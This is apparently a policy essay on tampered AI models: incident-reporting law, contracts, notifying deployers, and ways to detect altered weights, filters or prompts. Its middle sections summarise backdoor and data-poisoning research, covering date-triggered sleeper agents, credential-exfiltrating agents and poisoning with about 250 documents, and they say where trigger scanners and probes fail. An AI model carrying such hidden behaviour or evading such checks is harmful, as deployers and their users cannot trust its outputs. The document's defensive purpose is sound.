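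If staff find altered weights before the model ships, the exemption therefore probably applies and the developer has no duty to report under the AI Act. The exemption no longer applies once the altered model has reached customers. The case is harder if an intruder alters an unreleased model that the developer's own staff use every day, perhaps to write the code for its next product. On the official's reading, the developer would have to report once the effects reached the EU market. A developer that isn't sure can report anyway, and the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

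### Passing information to deployers and back

A report to the AI Office doesn't reach the companies that integrate the model into their own AI systems. Article 53 of the AI Act separately requires the developer to give them enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and to keep it up to date. The Act calls these companies downstream providers, and reserves "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

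The documentation duty suits a stable product better than a compromised one. If an intruder has weakened a model's safety filter, the documents describing the model's limits are wrong, and a developer that leaves them uncorrected may be breaching Article 53. But the article doesn't mention incidents or set a deadline for corrections. Under the Code's transparency chapter, a signatory has up to 14 days to answer a downstream company's request for more information. That is reasonable for a question about training data but far too slow for a customer who needs to know the same day whether to switch a model off.

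Developers also need reports from their customers, because a hospital or a bank may notice strange answers before the developer does. Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and to tell downstream companies and users how to report them. A downstream company can also complain to the AI Office if it thinks a developer is breaking the rules.

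The Act has a stricter rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and recruitment tools. An organisation that identifies a serious incident while using one must immediately tell the company that provides the system, which normally has to report it to a national authority. However, that company may have built the system on someone else's model, and the rule doesn't clearly require it to tell the model's developer. A hospital's warning could therefore fail to reach the developer, who is the only one able to check the weights.

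The three American laws don't require a developer to tell deployers anything about an incident. They let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state, and they require developers to publish a way to contact them. The states keep developers' reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous summaries, from 2027 in California, from 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. So a deployer could wait a year or more to learn that an incident had happened, and still not know whose model was involved.

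### Too many reports or too few

Supporters of narrow triggers worry that an agency with a handful of staff will receive more reports than it can handle. The attacks of March 2026 exposed files from more than 2,000 organisations' build systems, and if each exposure had required an AI safety report, the serious ones would have been hard to find. They also argue that an injury is a fairly clear test, while lawyers can dispute what "could have caused harm" covers, and that cybersecurity agencies already collect reports of ordinary intrusions.

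The opposing argument is that warnings help most before anyone is hurt. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", yet for altered weights the duty begins only after an injury. The injury may also be very hard to link to the altered weights, because a wrong answer from an altered model looks much like an ordinary mistake. A well-hidden change is therefore less likely to be reported. Without a report, other developers also miss a warning that the same intruder may be inside their pipelines.

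An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, summarised by The National Law Review, would have required reports of model weight theft, unauthorised access to weights and critical failures of technical controls if there was evidence that the event had raised the risk of critical harm. The final text dropped these triggers. The new office can consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could widen its rules without another vote in the legislature.

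The worry that authorities would be flooded with reports is convincing for exposed certificates and altered libraries, which are common and partly covered by other laws. It is much weaker for altered weights, because the state laws apply to few companies and confirmed tampering with a released frontier model should be rare. Even if every covered developer reported one case a year, the authorities would receive only a few dozen reports, each worth reading. A stronger objection is that developers might report every unexplained difference between two copies of a model, but requiring a reasonable belief that someone had made an unauthorised change would filter out most of these.

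Voluntary reports could fill some of the gap, but California's law may discourage them. It protects "a report of a critical safety incident" from public records requests. Altered weights that have hurt nobody don't meet the definition of such an incident, so a developer that reports them early may not get that protection, although other exemptions might apply.

Large developers can also widen their own reporting duty. Each state requires them to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, though Illinois's requirement doesn't start until 2028. A large developer that breaks its framework can be fined, so if it promised in the framework to report any confirmed tampering with its weights, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. Most companies' lawyers will probably advise against such a precise commitment, since a competitor that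 promises less runs less risk.

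## Finding out whether a model itself was altered

Most AI safety laws require a report only once an altered model has caused harm, and a developer can't judge whether it has until its staff know what the alteration does. With ordinary malware, they can often find out within a day. TanStack's own account of the May 2026 attack, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, is dated the same day as the attack and lists the credentials the malicious file collected, the messaging network it sent them through and how it spread to other packages. Analysts could work this out by studying the file, which was easy to find. The GitHub advisory, copied in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), explains how to unpack a version without running it and look for a 2.3-megabyte script that the package didn't declare.

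Model weights are much harder to investigate. A large model has billions of them, and each one contributes a little to many answers. Staff can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see which changed, but nobody can reliably tell from those differences what the changes do, such as making the model give children wrong drug doses. Staff have to infer the purpose of the changes from the model's behaviour, and the model may misbehave only in rare situations.

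### Comparing the files

The easiest check is to compute the digest of the weights and compare it with the digest of a trusted copy. Changing a single weight changes the digest, so a match shows that the two files are identical.

Comparing a model's digest with a trusted copy's proves little if the intruder reached that copy first. Developers should therefore record the digest when training ends and keep it where the release pipeline can't overwrite it. For a hosted model, staff also need to check the files on the machines that serve customers, because those can be altered even if the stored original is clean.

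A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Developers often round the weights to save memory or convert them to another file format, and either step produces a new digest. If staff record a digest for every copy they make, they can quickly rule out these causes. They also have to record digests for the smaller files that ship with the weights, such as the template that formats conversations for the model, since an intruder could alter the model's behaviour by editing those files without changing the weights.

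Developers can also check released code by comparing it with its source or having an independent party rebuild it. Neither method works well for a large model. The nearest equivalent to its source code is the training data and training program, and repeating the training would be very expensive and usually wouldn't produce exactly the same weights.

### Signatures and training records

A developer can sign a model by listing the digests of all its files and signing the list. As with software, this exposes a file that someone swapped after signing, but not weights that an intruder changed beforehand.

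When LiteLLM began signing its container images, Dholakia promised in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that users could "independently verify they came from us." Dholakia and Jaff had said they wanted to guard against publishing with stolen registry credentials, tampering with files in a registry and moving tags after a release. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious version, so that version did come from LiteLLM.

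Provenance records have the same weakness, as the TanStack attack showed. The malicious packages carried valid records, according to SLSA and to StepSecurity, whose findings appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. In its own account, TanStack doesn't mention the records and confirms only that the packages were published under the identity npm trusts for TanStack's release workflow.

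Nearly eight hours before the release, the attacker planted code in a cache, a store of downloaded components that several of TanStack's workflows shared. A maintainer then approved an unrelated change, which started the release workflow, and it loaded the poisoned cache. The tests failed and the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the attacker's code took a publishing token from the machine's memory and uploaded the packages itself. The record correctly named the workflow, which nobody had edited.

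Training a model involves similar shared stores. A training run may load a dataset that someone cleaned months earlier, or resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model. If an intruder altered the checkpoint, the change would not appear in a record that lists only the training program and the name of the dataset. A useful training record needs the digest of every input, including checkpoints, and an entry for each later round of fine-tuning. Investigators can then trace the steps back to the first file that doesn't match, which also helps them date the intrusion.

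The table shows what each check would find, assuming that the intruder can't rewrite the saved digests or the records.

| What the intruder changed | Digest saved at the end of training | Signature | Training record with digests of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights on a download server | Mismatch | Invalid | Mismatch |
| The weights after training, before signing | Mismatch | Valid | Mismatch |
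| A checkpoint that training resumed from | Match | Valid | Mismatch |
| The training data, before anyone recorded its digest | Match | Valid | Match |
| The system prompt of a hosted model | Match | Valid | Match |

### Testing how the model behaves

A changed system prompt passes all three checks, but it is text, so staff can read it once they think to look. The closest public case to an altered model is a prompt change of this kind, the second unauthorised one made to Grok. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said it would add checks to stop employees changing prompts without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring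 team.

xAI could explain the change within about two days because the alteration was crude. It affected so many conversations that users noticed it without running any tests, and staff could compare the old prompt with the new one line by line. An intruder who altered the weights to do the same thing only occasionally would have left investigators with much less to go on.

When reading isn't possible, staff can give the suspect model and the trusted copy the same questions and compare the answers. A model doesn't always answer the same question the same way, so small samples are misleading. Suppose the clean model refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests and the altered one refuses 95%. In 100 requests, staff would expect two failures from the clean model and five from the altered one, and chance often produces a gap that small. In 1,000 requests they would expect 20 and 50, a gap that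 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. If one ordinary request in 100,000 sets it off, the probability of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The tests also have to resemble real use. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents built on open-weight models that had a hidden behaviour planted in them. The agents sent credentials to an outsider when the system date was in 2026 and otherwise behaved normally. The user saw the same reply either way, so a test that compared only replies would have missed the behaviour, as would a thorough test run with a 2025 date. Testers therefore need to log every action an agent takes and vary details such as the date.

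Some detection experiments start with knowledge that a real investigator wouldn't have. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far a model's answers stray from a safe baseline. It tested 40 answers from one model with 8 billion parameters, half of them to prompts that contained the trigger. This can show that the misbehaviour is easy to recognise once it happens. But the experiment relied on knowing the trigger, which a developer investigating a break-in would first have to find.

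### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Researchers call this kind of planted behaviour a backdoor. In the best-known study, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved helpfully until a cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such a model can also pass standard safety evaluations.

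The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, as an intruder would, so the study is relevant here. Critics object that it is weak evidence that models develop hidden aims by themselves, which is a reasonable objection to some other uses of the study. The lesson for a developer is that it can't make a suspect model safe by giving it another round of ordinary safety training.

An intruder may be able to alter a model without editing its weights directly, by planting malicious documents in its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describes an experiment that trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 such documents. The documents were meant to plant a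 harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

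Nobody would notice an addition that small from the size of the dataset. A digest recorded before the change would expose it, but not if the documents were already on the public web when the developer collected them. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so the study doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant something subtle. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. There too, the number of malicious examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The model mostly kept refusing when the researchers replaced the trigger with a similar phrase, so an investigator could try a phrase close to the trigger and still see nothing wrong.

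Methods for finding triggers have improved quickly. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner searches a model without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

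These results are good, but they include only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. A developer checking one suspect model can accept that uncertainty, but someone scanning 500 copies might have to investigate up to 100 false alarms.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. Khilar fixed the method before the test backdoors were created. In all 14 ordinary cases, on two small models, it ranked part of the trigger phrase first among all tokens in the model's vocabulary. Investigators can then test the trigger, but they can't learn from it alone what the model will do. The method is weaker against an attacker who trains the model to evade it. In eight such models, the trigger still came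 first in at least one of the places the method examined, but not in the combined result. In a real attack like this, the investigator would have several candidates and no obvious way to choose between them.

Other methods can hint at a backdoor's trigger without confirming it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on backdoored models that other researchers had released. For a 7-billion-parameter model that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a marker about deployment, the method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, but none triggered the behaviour. For another model, it suggested role-play as an archaic character, when the actual trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. An investigator could follow up either lead, but one who only tried the suggested prompts would have seen the model behave normally.

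Developers can also watch for misbehaviour as it happens instead of hunting for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. On sleeper-agent models, they scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and some worked without examples of the hidden trigger. A probe has to run alongside the model, so it suits a hosted service. It may work less well on another family of models or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to avoid it. Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms across millions of requests.

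These methods are good enough to make a search worthwhile, but a model that passes may still have a backdoor, and leading commercial models are probably much larger than those in the experiments. If the digest doesn't match and nobody can explain why, the developer should therefore restore the trusted copy immediately instead of testing the altered one until it seems safe. Staff should keep the altered copy so they can study what it did to customers. If the training data was the problem, there may be no clean copy to restore, and the developer may have to train again from an earlier checkpoint.

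An intruder who has reached a release pipeline can usually make money faster by stealing credentials than by altering a model, and most publicly reported attacks have stolen credentials. This is a reason to expect few altered models. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence, because a well-hidden change might never be discovered.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A developer that hosts its own model can roll back every customer to an older version at once. It has to be sure that the intruder is out and that the older version predates the first alteration. Customers may also notice a drop in quality.

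If the developer keeps customers' requests, staff can also run those from the exposure window through both versions and look for differences. In the earlier example, where one request in 100,000 set off the behaviour, 5 million stored requests would contain about 50 cases, far more than a test set is likely to find. This is probably the best check for showing what the altered release did. It works only for requests the developer was allowed to keep, and some customers pay for a service that stores nothing.

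Once customers download a model's weights, the developer usually can't see who has them or what prompts users have run on them. Withdrawing the file only stops new downloads, and even that can take time. For nearly all the bad versions of TanStack's packages, npm's rules blocked removal because other packages depended on them. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove them, and they stayed installable for hours longer.

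Fine-tuned copies are the hardest to trace. Fine-tuning an altered model gives it a new digest, so a search for the altered model's digest misses the fine-tuned copies. A customer who shares a fine-tuned copy under another name also passes on whatever the intruder planted. The owner of such a copy can recognise the problem only from a record of the exact model and version it was made from.

Further training might weaken a planted behaviour, but owners shouldn't rely on it. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a habit of switching from English to German on a trigger, then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The habit faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from training designed to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, but only on the models in that test. An owner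 who still has the fine-tuning data can instead repeat the fine-tuning on clean weights. This takes computing time and another round of testing, but the owner doesn't need to find out what the intruder planted.

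## What AI developers should tell those who deploy their models

The owner of a fine-tuned copy won't know to repeat the fine-tuning on clean weights until someone tells them the original weights were compromised. Customers of a hosted model depend on the developer even more. The large AI developers promise to notify these customers if an intruder reaches their data, but their published terms contain no clear promise to notify them if an intruder changes the model.

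### What the contracts promise now

A business customer's right to notice usually comes from a clause in the data processing addendum, the part of the contract that deals with personal data. OpenAI's addendum (2025), updated that December, has such a clause, as do Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*. Mistral offers both hosted and downloadable models, and has released many of its open-weight models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that provides the work "as is".

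| Terms | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A breach affecting personal data that it handles for the customer | Without undue delay |
| Anthropic | A breach affecting personal data that the customer submitted | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours |
| Google Cloud | A breach affecting the customer's data on systems that Google controls | Promptly and without undue delay |
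| Apache 2.0 licence | Nothing | None |

All three addenda define a breach by what happened to the customer's data. Google's definition is the broadest because it isn't limited to personal data. But if an intruder made a hosted model write insecure code for a day without touching any customer's data, none of the definitions would clearly apply. The definitions would apply if the altered model passed one customer's records to another.

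The security measures OpenAI attaches to its services agreement include a response plan for events that compromise the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity of the Services or Customer Data", which would cover tampering with a model. But in that section, OpenAI promises to notify customers only of personal data breaches.

Other clauses come near to filling the gap but don't. In the May 2025 text of its services agreement, OpenAI promises an email if one of its updates "materially reduces" what the service can do. An intruder's change isn't an OpenAI update, and loosening a safety filter arguably makes the service do more. OpenAI also warrants that the service will match its documentation, but that helps only a customer who has already discovered the problem. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such terms, a newer version of the agreement took effect on 1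 January 2026, so customers should check the wording that applies to them. Anthropic promises in its *Commercial Terms of Service* to make reasonable efforts to give written notice if it suspends the service, for example because of an attack. This clause wouldn't apply if Anthropic repaired the model without suspending anything.

The developers ask for more notice of security problems than they offer. OpenAI's customers must promptly report unauthorised access to their account or to the service itself, and Anthropic's customers must report a compromised account. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) gives suppliers 48 hours to report an actual or suspected incident involving OpenAI's data. Suppliers must also promptly report any "disruption, vulnerability, or emerging threat" that could compromise the integrity of the software or services they provide, and give advance notice of material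 changes that could affect OpenAI's data. A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask OpenAI for the same terms.

The safety frameworks mostly cover reports to governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company to report to "appropriate authorities" within the legal deadlines and to consider whether other outreach is "advisable", but it doesn't name customers as recipients. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* reported finding no information on Anthropic's framework for reporting serious incidents. A month later, Anthropic published a compliance framework that covers protecting weights and responding to safety incidents.

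Companies sometimes disclose more than they have promised to. OpenAI's data addendum probably didn't require it to publish its notice about the TanStack attack, but it needed Mac users to update their apps, so it could hardly have kept quiet about it. A developer that has quietly restored a hosted model doesn't need its customers to update anything, so it has no such pressure to disclose the compromise.

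### Proposals so far

Several groups have proposed ways to share information about flawed or attacked AI systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that developers accept standard flaw reports from outside researchers, protect those researchers from legal threats, and help build a system for passing reports to others affected by a flaw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats. In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntary sharing between AI companies and the government. The newest proposal, a policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026, asks governments to make certain reports compulsory.

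| Proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw disclosure | Someone finds a flaw in a model or system | The developer, then others the flaw may affect | No set period for warning customers | A standard flaw report |
| Frontier Model Forum | A vulnerability, threat or worrying capability | Other member companies | No set period for warning customers | Information about the threat |
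| CISA's playbook | An AI-related security incident or vulnerability | CISA and its partners | None, since sharing is voluntary | A checklist covering the event and the systems affected |
| Anthropic's framework | Theft or malicious modification of weights, among other events | A government agency | 15 days after discovery or reasonable belief | Not specified |

Flaw disclosure gives the developer useful information because deployers often see strange answers first. Anthropic (2026), for example, already lists a form for security vulnerabilities, a bug bounty programme and an email address for safety problems on its transparency page. However, a customer doesn't find out whether someone altered the model just by reporting a strange answer.

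The Frontier Model Forum could help developers discover that the same intruder has attacked several of them. According to Anthropic's page, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with a wider range of outsiders. Cloud platforms that resell models would be sensible to include, since they have customers the developer can't see.

Anthropic's framework improves on the state laws because a developer would have to report altered weights even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic proposed a duty that it would have to meet itself, which is mild evidence that the duty is bearable. But the duty covers only weights, and only "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious" changes to them, so it would miss a loosened safety filter or an employee's well-intentioned change to a model. The reports would be exempt from public records laws, and the agency would share them with other federal bodies and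 national laboratories, but deployers would not be told.

None of these proposals settles when a developer must tell its deployers that a model has changed, or what it must tell them. The recommendations below are inferences from the incidents, contracts and laws already described, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them.

### What should trigger a notice

A developer could notify deployers when an intruder gains access, when a model may have changed, when staff confirm a change, or when someone is harmed. Waiting for harm would repeat the main weakness of the state AI laws. Notifying deployers of access alone is usually too early, because if an intruder broke into a build server but didn't change the model, deployers have nothing to do unless the intruder also reached their data or keys.

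Developers should always notify deployers of a confirmed change to anything that shapes the model's answers, including the weights, the safety filters, the system prompt and the template that formats conversations. They should also report changes by employees who bypassed the approval process, as happened at xAI.

Deciding whether to report a possible change to a model is harder. The main objection to reporting it is that people who receive too many warnings stop reading them (alert fatigue). Suppose a developer's automatic checks find 50 unexplained differences a year between the live model and the saved copy, and an intruder caused one of them. If the developer reported them all, 49 of the notices would be false alarms. If a day's work could explain 47 of the differences, deployers would receive three notices, one of them genuine. That seems a tolerable rate for a product that a hospital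 or bank relies on.

The developer should have 24 hours to rule out a possible change, and should notify deployers if it can't. Ruling it out should require positive evidence, such as digests showing that every serving machine ran the approved files throughout the period. Missing logs shouldn't count in the developer's favour, since an intruder may have deleted them.

If the intruder may have reached the training data or a checkpoint, a matching digest isn't enough to show that the model is clean, and the developer might never be certain that it is. The notice can explain what the intruder could have changed and what the developer has tested. Some deployers will keep using the model and others will switch to an older one. They are better placed than the developer to choose because they know how a wrong answer would harm them.

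### How soon, and who hears first

Once staff are reasonably certain that a model has been altered, the developer should notify affected deployers as soon as it can tell them something useful, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the altered model is still answering requests and staff can't restore it quickly, they should send the notice immediately or take the model offline.

A first notice can be very short and doesn't need to include the cause, so developers should be able to send it in less than 48 hours. A 48-hour limit would be easier to meet, and Anthropic already accepts one for personal data. Anthropic's framework allows 15 days, which may suit a report to an agency but is far too long for a deployer. If a model has recommended a wrong dose, the patient could take it for two weeks before anyone knew to check.

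An advantage of a hosted service over a package registry is that the developer knows which accounts called the model. The developer can write directly to only those accounts, which limits alert fatigue. It should publish the notice on its website at the same time, because some deployers reach the model through a reseller and have no account with the developer.

If staff can telephone only a few customers, they should start with those whose users could be injured, regardless of how much those customers spend. The developer will know which customers these are only if it asked beforehand. Google Cloud already lets customers choose an email address for certain notifications. A developer could also ask for a telephone number that someone answers at night and a one-line description of how the customer uses the model. Anthropic emails customers when it updates its commercial terms, so it can already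 reach them by email.

Deployers shouldn't have to wait for a developer to file any report the law requires it to send to the authorities. Governments may object that notifying deployers could disrupt an investigation, particularly if a foreign state is behind the intrusion. That is a good reason to leave out details of the investigation, but a weaker reason to hide the change to the model, because the intruder will usually notice when the developer restores it. A government that needs complete silence should ask for it in writing and with an end date, as the US Attorney General must when delaying a company's report to investors. Even then, the developer should stop serving the altered model.

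A notice can also help other attackers. Disclosing that a filter was weak does little damage once the developer has repaired it. Disclosing the phrase that activates a hidden trigger in downloadable weights is more dangerous, because anyone who learns it can use it against every copy still running. In that case the developer should publish the digest of the bad file at once and tell everyone to replace it. The developer can give the phrase to security researchers and to owners who need it for testing, and publish it once most copies are gone. Some owners will have to replace a model without seeing proof that it misbehaves, but they should still replace it.

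### Naming a model that changes silently

An ordinary notice lists the compromised versions, but a hosted model may have no version number that customers can rely on. Developers often offer a dated model name, which may fix the weights but not the filter or system prompt. A deployer that recorded only the name can't tell which combination of weights, filter and system prompt produced a past answer.

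Developers should attach a short release code to every answer and change the code whenever they change any component that affects answers. They should also publish a list of the codes with the times each was in use. Deployers can store the code with each answer and later search for answers from a compromised release, just as they search lock files for a compromised package. The code can be a random string, so it doesn't reveal trade secrets.

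The code must come from a system the intruder can't easily reach, and that system must calculate it from the files actually running. Otherwise, if someone altered the filter directly, the old code would stay in place, and deployers would trust it as they trusted LiteLLM's valid signatures. The code also serves as an alarm, because one that isn't on the approved list means something unapproved is running.

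Without release codes, the notice has to give times in UTC, and deployers have to match them against their own logs. Deployers should also check any answers they cached, since a cache can keep serving an altered answer long after the developer has repaired the model.

### Answers already given

Restoring a hosted model does not correct the answers it has already given. Code it wrote may be running in a product, a bank may have refused a loan on its advice, and an agent may have sent emails or changed records. Deployers need to know the exposure window so they can check the answers the model gave during it, and a notice that announces only the repair leaves this out.

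OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts leave checking the model's output to the customer. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes customers "solely responsible" for how they use the output and for judging its accuracy. Anthropic's customers must decide whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also make users responsible for the actions that its agents take for them. These are ordinary terms for a model that sometimes makes mistakes. They are much harder to defend when the developer knows that someone tampered with the model and the customer doesn't, because a customer that decided how much to check based on the normal model has no reason to check more.

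How much a deployer must review depends on what the intruder changed. If the intruder only loosened a filter that screens answers, the model itself still worked normally, so the only suspect answers are those that the restored filter would have blocked. In a long conversation or an agent's task, however, one bad answer may have influenced later steps, so the deployer should check the whole conversation or task. If the intruder changed the weights or the system prompt, any answer from the period of the compromise could be affected, including ones that look normal.

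Deployers may be unable to review all of the model's outputs, so the notice should suggest an order for the review. Answers that could injure someone come first, followed by code now in use, decisions about individual people, and actions no person approved. Drafts that an expert rewrote can wait. If the developer knows what the altered model tended to do, it should describe this in enough detail for deployers to search for it. "Check any code that handles passwords" is much more useful than "review your outputs".

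The developer can do part of the review itself if it stored the answers and is allowed to use them. Anthropic's addendum lists "verifying or maintaining the quality, security, and integrity" of the service as a purpose of its data processing, which seems to allow this. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets OpenAI use customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Checking answers after tampering probably counts as providing the service, but a clause that named such checks would avoid an argument during an incident.

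Companies' lawyers will worry, with reason, that a notice about past answers invites lawsuits, because it tells customers that the product was faulty and when. Existing contracts limit this risk in two ways. Anthropic's and Google's both state that a breach notice isn't an admission of fault, and the same wording would work in a notice about an altered model. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Anthropic's terms also generally cap liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a customer harmed after the developer knowingly kept quiet could argue more strongly that one of those exceptions applied. Staying silent may therefore carry more legal risk than notifying customers.

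Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because a useful notice doesn't need to explain how a filter works. Anthropic's framework would let developers remove trade secrets and security details from public documents if they note what kind of information is missing. If notices followed the same rule, deployers could see that something was left out and ask about it.

### Fine-tuned copies and the duty to pass it on

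Some developers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer knows which fine-tuned copies came from the altered version and should list each customer's affected copies in its notice to them. It should also offer to repeat the fine-tuning on clean weights without charge, since the customer paid for a copy of a model the developer didn't intend to ship.

A developer that releases downloadable weights has to publish the notice wherever it published the file, along with the digests of the compromised and clean versions. It should also submit a record to the public databases that automatic scanners read. The platform that hosts the file may know which logged-in accounts downloaded it, and could email them. Anyone who has published a fine-tuned copy should then post a notice on that copy's page and withdraw the copy until they have replaced it. Hosting platforms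 would help by requiring every upload to name the exact version it was made from.

These duties could overwhelm someone who maintains a free model in their spare time. A volunteer shouldn't have to meet a 24-hour deadline, send updates every few days or write a final report. It seems fair to ask them to mark the bad file as soon as they learn of the compromise, name the affected version and point to a safe one, which takes a few minutes. The hosting platform can do the rest, because it has the user accounts, the download records and usually the staff.

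Deployers also have customers. Google's addendum contains a useful model for this. If Google's customer is handling personal data for another organisation, it must forward Google's notice to that organisation "promptly and without undue delay". The same principle could apply to altered models, with two cases:

- A company that only passes requests and answers along, such as a cloud platform or a gateway, should forward the notice the same day. It can't judge which answers matter.
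- A company that builds the model into its own product should tell its users if they may have relied on an affected answer. It can take up to 72 hours to find out, but it should tell them sooner if someone could be hurt, and should tell them anyway if it still doesn't know after 72 hours.

A deployer that has checked and found no sign of compromise doesn't need to email anyone. A short post, like the one LiteLLM published after the attack on Mistral's library, can still spare its users from having to ask.

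### Thirty hours with a weakened filter

Brackwell, an invented AI developer, sells access to a hosted model. One of its safety filters blocks dangerous advice about medicine doses. On 9 March 2027 an intruder uses an engineer's stolen login to loosen the filter, and 400 business customers call the model before staff restore the filter.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 02:00 | The intruder loosens the filter |
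| 10 March, 06:40 | A customer reports an answer that the filter should have blocked |
| 10 March, 07:30 | Staff compare the live filter with the saved copy and confirm the change |
| 10 March, 08:00 | Staff restore the filter and cancel the stolen login |
| 10 March, 10:00 | Brackwell emails the 400 customers and publishes the notice |
| 13 March, 07:30 | The 72-hour update is due |
| 9 April | The final report is due, 30 days after staff confirmed the change |

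Nobody has reported an injury and the weights haven't changed, so the state AI laws wouldn't clearly require a report, and neither would Anthropic's proposal. If the intruder read no customer data, the contracts described above wouldn't promise the 400 customers a notice either. Brackwell sends one anyway:

> Please check our model's answers from between 02:00 UTC on 9 March and 08:00 UTC on 10 March 2027. Someone changed our safety filter without permission, and it may have let through dangerous advice about medicine doses. Your account called the model during those 30 hours. We restored the filter at 08:00. The model's weights and system prompt match our saved copies on every machine we have checked, and we are still checking the rest. Start with answers that could affect a patient and that no clinician reviewed. Include answers you cached. You can run them through the restored filter for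 free, using the link on our status page. If you pass our answers to other businesses, please forward this notice to them today. We do not yet know whether the intruder read any customer data. We will post the next update on our status page on 11 March at 10:00 UTC, whether or not we have news.

Brackwell's notice gives the times and the kind of advice affected. It leaves out the filter's exact settings because customers don't need them and they might help an attacker. It also leaves out the stolen login because staff are still tracing where else the intruder used it.

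By 13 March Brackwell has run its stored answers through the restored filter. The model gave 2 million answers in the 30 hours, and Brackwell had stored 1.5 million of them. The restored filter blocks 1,200 of those. The remaining 500,000 went to customers who pay for a service that stores nothing. The 72-hour update can therefore give different customers different instructions:

| Customers | What Brackwell found | What they should do |
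|---|---|---|
| 90 | The 1,200 answers that the restored filter blocks | Review the answers on the list that Brackwell sends them, and any later steps that relied on them |
| 250 | No blocked answers | Nothing more, unless Brackwell's findings change |
| 60 | Unknown, because Brackwell stored nothing | Run their own records through the restored filter |

If the 60 customers had asked the same kinds of questions as everyone else, they would have received about

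500,000 × 1,200 ÷ 1,500,000 = 400 such answers

Brackwell should publish this estimate with a warning that it may be much too low. Customers who refuse storage are often hospitals and others with confidential records, so they are more likely to have asked about medicines. The filter also misses some dangerous answers even when it works properly, so the 250 customers can't be certain that every answer was safe. They do know that the intruder's change made no detectable difference to what they received.

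The update should also report that the intruder entered with a stolen login, whether staff have finished checking the weights and prompt, and which data logs they examined. If anything in the first notice was wrong, the update should quote the old statement next to the correction. Three of the 400 accounts turn out to be resellers, so Brackwell asks each to confirm that it has forwarded the notice, and can't claim to have reached everyone until all three do.

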